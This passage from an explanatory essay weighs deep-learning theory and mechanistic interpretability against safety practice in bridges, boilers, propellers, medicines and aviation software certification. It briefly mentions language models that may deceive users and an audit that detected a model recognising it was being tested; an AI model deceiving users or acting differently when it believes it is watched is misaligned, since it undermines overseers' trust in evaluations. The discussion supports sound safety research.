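Simon and colleagues reply that theory could still provide a foundation for interpretability. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions in the activations, that circuits occupy identifiable places, that only a few features matter on any input, and that large computations are built from smaller reusable ones. With a theory, they could predict when each assumption holds. This would have helped with editing facts in networks, because Hase and colleagues found that where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where to change it.

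With theory, researchers could also explain why training produces a particular mechanism, instead of only describing it afterwards. Wang and Murfet's experiments are an early attempt, though one of their two bracket experiments worked for a reason they hadn't predicted. The results are encouraging for a toy task, but researchers are still far from predicting whether a language model will deceive its users.

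Sceptics object that able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have only recently given theorists so many regularities to explain, and that experiments on them are quick. They also argue that partial theories are already useful, and μP supports this for choosing learning rates. Theory's help with interpretability is still mostly a plan. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among the problems they hope to see solved in the next decade. Without that definition, a theory can't predict which features a network will learn.

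## What other engineering fields show

Some argue that people trust bridges and aircraft because engineers understand how they work. No theory gives engineers that understanding of large neural networks, so, on this argument, people shouldn't rely on networks for anything important, or engineers should build them differently.

The claim about networks is mostly true. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that opacity is a problem not only for safety but also where the law requires a decision to be explainable. The claim about bridges and aircraft is weaker. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge used the most advanced theory of suspension bridges of their day, but the bridge twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened. Their theory covered the steady push of the wind but not the oscillations that wind can start in a flexible deck.

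In aviation, too, understanding a system is one safeguard among several. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks in service. It also notes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system.

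### Machines that came before their theory

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limits of such engines. Simon and colleagues note that people also developed aeroplanes before there was a theory of them, through trial and error and by observing nature.

Early engine builders managed without a theory partly because an engine did only one job, at a steady pace, with steam barely above atmospheric pressure. In the nineteenth century builders moved to much higher pressures, and exploding boilers killed thousands of people. Inspectors came to require a safety margin. They might test a boiler with cold water at 150 pounds per square inch before allowing it to work at 100.

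This test works because a boiler that withstands one pressure should also withstand any lower pressure, at least until it corrodes. Neural networks seldom have such a scale, since a model that answers a hard question correctly can still get an easy one wrong. The nearest equivalent is the size of an image change in formal verification, where a proof that a network is robust to changes of one size also covers every smaller change.

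Propeller designers had a more systematic substitute for theory, which the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). No theory of the time was accurate enough to pick the best propeller shape, so from 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested dozens of models in a wind tunnel, systematically varying features such as pitch and blade width.

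They did have a rule for scaling up from models. For blades of a given shape,

thrust = ρ n² D⁴ f(V/nD)

Here ρ is the density of the air, n is the number of turns per second, D is the diameter and V is the forward speed. Nobody could calculate the function f reliably, but values measured on a model also applied to larger propellers. A 3-foot model that turns 30 times a second and moves at 54 feet per second has a V/nD of 0.6. So does a 9-foot propeller that turns 20 times a second and moves at 108 feet per second. The value of f is therefore the same for both, and the larger propeller produces 36 times as much thrust.

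The rule leaves out some effects, and it fails when the blade tips get close to the speed of sound. Designers could cope with this because they knew how fast their propellers would turn. Developers of language models use a similar method when they test one change at a time on a small model, and μP gives them a scaling rule for the learning rate. But a propeller operates only in air, at speeds its designer can list, while nobody can list everything people will type into a chatbot.

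Medicines may be the closest comparison to neural networks, because people use both in varied conditions that nobody fully understands. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until 1971. Researchers still disagree about how lithium steadies moods. American regulators require evidence from controlled trials that a medicine works and is safe enough, but they don't require a known mechanism.

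Drug trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the medicine to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Once a million people take the medicine, there will be about 100 cases. Regulators therefore move from small trials to larger ones and keep collecting reports after approval.

Knowing how a drug works can still help researchers decide which harms to look for. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Garret FitzGerald's group had raised the possibility of this risk in 1999, after studying how drugs of this type affect blood vessels.

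Networks lack some of these safeguards. Evidence about a drug builds up over the years because its molecule stays the same, but a developer may replace a language model after a few months and can release the new one to every user in a day.

### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

Machine-learning researchers argued about this history in public in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, who was accepting an award for work with Ben Recht, told the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Rahimi granted that alchemy had often worked and helped people make glass, dyes and medicines. But alchemists believed they could turn other metals into gold, and Rahimi didn't want systems used in health care or public debate to rest on that kind of knowledge.

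One of Rahimi's examples was an email from an engineer whose team's error rate had jumped from under 25% to almost 100% after someone on another team changed how a software library rounded numbers. Rahimi asked researchers for more simple experiments and simple theorems to explain such failures.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that the charge was insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. In his view, researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was missing, even though the networks worked.

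LeCun's examples show that engineers can make progress without a theory, but the history of boilers shows that the results may not be safe. Rahimi hadn't asked anyone to stop building networks, so he and LeCun disagreed less than their argument suggested. Goodfire reads the history differently from LeCun, saying that technology and basic science usually advance together and that AI is a surprising exception.

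### An evolved circuit

Goodfire also likens ordinary training to selective breeding and its own approach to genetic engineering. For thousands of years, breeders improved wheat and horses without knowing about genes, but they had to accept any other traits that came with the ones they chose. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex found that a search that judges only results can produce stranger things than a designer would.

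Thompson used a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. The goal was a circuit that could tell a slow electrical signal (1,000 cycles a second) from a fast one (10,000), using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. A program tried 50 random configurations on the real chip and scored the output of each. It then made new configurations by mixing and slightly altering the best ones, and repeated the process for thousands of generations.

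The final circuit worked with fewer than 40 of the cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They probably influenced the others through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects, which chip designers normally try to keep out of their circuits. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it worked reliably only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved.

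The program scored only the output, so nothing stopped it from using these physical effects. Networks trained by gradient descent avoid this problem because their weights and arithmetic define what they compute, so the same weights give the same outputs on another chip, apart from rounding. But a network can still depend on accidents of its training data. The bracket-counting model failed on long lists, much as Thompson's circuit failed outside its range of temperatures.

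Thompson later tested candidate circuits on several chips at once, in different conditions, and evolved circuits that tolerated more variation. Machine learning developers usually apply the same remedy by training on more varied data, and it works for the conditions they thought to include.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Even a designed system can be hard to understand from the outside, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, and treated three games it could run, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as its behaviours. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would recover what engineers already knew about the chip.

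In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a microprocessor in turn and checked which of three games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Suppose only Donkey Kong needs to subtract numbers as it starts. Removing any essential transistor from the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong. That transistor helps with subtraction, whatever the numbers are for, but a neuroscientist might have reported it as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

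The other methods also found patterns. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the picture, for example. A statistical method that splits the activity into a few components picked out the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

Researchers who ablate parts of networks can make the same mistake. An attention head that matters for one task and not for two others may perform a general operation that only the first task requires. However, Jonas and Kording observed only three complicated behaviours. Someone trying to understand the chip could have written tiny programs, such as one that adds two numbers, and followed the signals through the transistors.

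Hobbyists had already reconstructed the chip's wiring from photographs, and the simulation relied on their work. People who know what an adder or a memory register looks like can read a diagram of that wiring. In neural networks too, recognising the right concept can matter as much as having the data. Nanda and colleagues could explain how a network does modular addition because they recognised the trigonometry it uses. The experiment also gives a reason to test new interpretability tools on compiled networks such as Tracr's.

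### The complex-systems critique

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that it is a mistake to search for mechanisms in large networks because these networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole doesn't reduce to simple steps. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

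They also argue that a large model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is smaller by a factor of a billion or more. If such a short explanation were possible, they write, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns will also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

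Finally, they point to the field's record:

- Saliency maps are pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network used. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset.
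- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The comparison with weather supports the critics less than it seems to. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but their computer models apply the physics of moving air to small blocks of the atmosphere. This works because physicists know how the motion of molecules produces pressure and temperature. Nobody has an equivalent account of how neurons produce a chatbot's behaviour. Interpretability researchers also usually work at a higher level than single neurons, grouping activity into features and circuits.

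The argument about size holds for explanations that must be small enough for a person to hold in mind, but the explanations that Leo Gao and ARC want can be larger.

Unusual cases are a more serious problem, and the quotation network did fail at 55 words. But the problem applies at least as much to representation engineering, the critics' proposal, in which researchers find patterns of activity that represent broad traits and strengthen or suppress them. A single direction for "honesty" leaves out more detail than a circuit does, and honesty steering did harm in AuditBench. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so the essay's preference for it isn't neutral.

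In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that the number of success stories is rising fast. Some have come since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, including the bracket-counting prediction and the discovery of Claude Opus 4.6's mismatched training examples. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, is closer to what the critics recommend, because researchers needed only one direction for "this is a test". Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns have been roughly nonexistent now looks too strong, but nobody has given a full mechanistic account of a large model.

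The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. ARC's matching sampling principle implies nearly the opposite about a network's average behaviour, but the question is still open for trained networks.

### How aviation software gets approved

Certification tests the engineering argument in practice, because regulators have to decide what evidence to accept in place of an explanation. DO-178C, the standard that European and American regulators accept for aircraft software, starts from written requirements, such as "Warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up." Engineers break these into more detailed requirements, write code for each, and record which lines of code and which tests belong to which requirement. Reviewers can also trace code back to its requirements,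 and developers have to remove or justify any line that serves none.

How much evidence the developers need depends on the design assurance level, or DAL. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects, and level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The landing-gear warning needs three:

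| Below 500 feet? | Gear up? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

Comparing the top row with each of the others shows that both conditions matter. These coverage measurements help reveal code that the tests never exercised.

Test coverage and links to requirements reveal almost nothing about a neural network. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage. An engineer can say which requirement a line of code serves, but can't do the same for an individual weight. An FAA research plan concludes that tracing low-level details to requirements isn't appropriate or feasible for many kinds of AI.

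Testing alone isn't enough at the highest safety level, where a failure would destroy an airliner. Regulators expect such a failure to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. For ordinary software, engineers rely instead on a disciplined process and on people being able to read the code.

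### What regulators ask of learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules before it approves many applications. It asks for "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the data and the training. Applicants must define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test the network on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. They must also show that the network still behaves correctly after they move it from the training computers to the aircraft.

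EASA asks for enough explanation that engineers can investigate faults and pilots can use the output sensibly. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects extra safety measures when full insight into a model's internal logic isn't achievable, so it doesn't require a complete account of the mechanism.

Having a pilot check the output is one such measure, but EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and that people may trust a system too much or too little.

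The FAA has started from particular applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the network is at level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with the existing rules. Darren Cofer, one of the researchers who describe the case, works for Collins.

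In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed properties of a trained network that it wants applicants to measure, including how closely the outputs match the expected ones, how much a slight change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. An engineer can measure these without knowing the network's mechanism. The FAA also wants to start where mistakes do less harm. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency's plan to gain experience with experimental aircraft and small drones, without first demanding the assurance a passenger airline would need.

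SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It treats the trained model and the code that prepares its data as one unit, the machine learning constituent. Engineers write requirements for this unit, so they don't have to trace each weight to a requirement. They then check the data, the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. The ordinary software that runs the network still has to meet DO-178C, the existing standard for aircraft software.

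According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes levels A and B. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

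| | Main approach | Limits so far | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | General rules on data, training, testing and human oversight | No level A or B components at first | First proposal published, not yet final |
| FAA | Evidence agreed for each application | Low-risk uses first | Method agreed for the Collins network |
| SAE and EUROCAE | Shared development standard | Up to level C | Draft |

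EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

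Researchers are looking for ways to reach level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the centre of the runway after landing. Networks estimate its position and heading from three cameras, and the autopilot steers using those estimates. The report was written for the FAA but isn't FAA policy.

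Using three cameras has limited benefit because glare or snow can mislead all of them at once, and networks trained on similar images are likely to make similar mistakes. If each network made a serious error on one landing in 1,000, and the errors were independent, all three would fail together on one landing in a billion. Shared causes of error would make joint failures more frequent than that.

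Paul and colleagues build their safety case around three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the engineers must have specified the right behaviour, the system must carry it out, and anything in the system that the specification doesn't call for must do no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is particularly hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can point to the parts that the specification doesn't call for. Mechanistic interpretability could help if it became reliable enough.

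Engineers can also put a learned component under the control of a simpler one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the system during flight and can hand control to a backup. If the monitor and backup are simple enough, engineers can certify them in the usual way. Stockfish's move generator similarly protects against illegal moves. Run-time assurance needs a rule that detects danger early enough for the backup to take over, and such a rule is easier to write for an aircraft's height than for a chatbot's advice.

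### What carries over to networks

Researchers have better access to the inside of a network than Newcomen had to the inside of a cylinder. They can also repeat experiments almost exactly. A researcher can run a network twice on the same text, once with a neuron ablated, and attribute any difference to the ablation, apart from small rounding effects. A drug trial has to average over many people because it can't give one patient both the drug and a placebo at the same time. Jonas and Kording had similar access to their chip, but their analyses still didn't reveal how it processed information.

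Their chip was also easier to analyze than a trained network because its designers gave its parts set purposes. The adder, for example, adds in every game. Nobody assigns purposes to the attention heads in GPT-2, and its backup heads contribute only when other heads stop working. Testing such a part in one situation may therefore reveal little about what it does in another.

Engineers usually limit how a machine's parts can affect one another. They can test a fuel pump separately because it connects to the rest of the aircraft through only a few pipes and wires. But in a transformer, all the layers share one residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. These form about 41 billion pairs that might interact, and larger groups may matter too.

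Engineers also normally write the specification before they build. Collins could write one for its altitude network because an ordinary algorithm already did the same job. That algorithm can presumably supply correct answers for as many test cases as the engineers want. Chatbot developers write down how a model should behave, but not precisely enough to prove that the model complies. For most networks, the training data partly take the place of a specification, but they can leave important questions open, as Wang and Murfet's bracket examples did.
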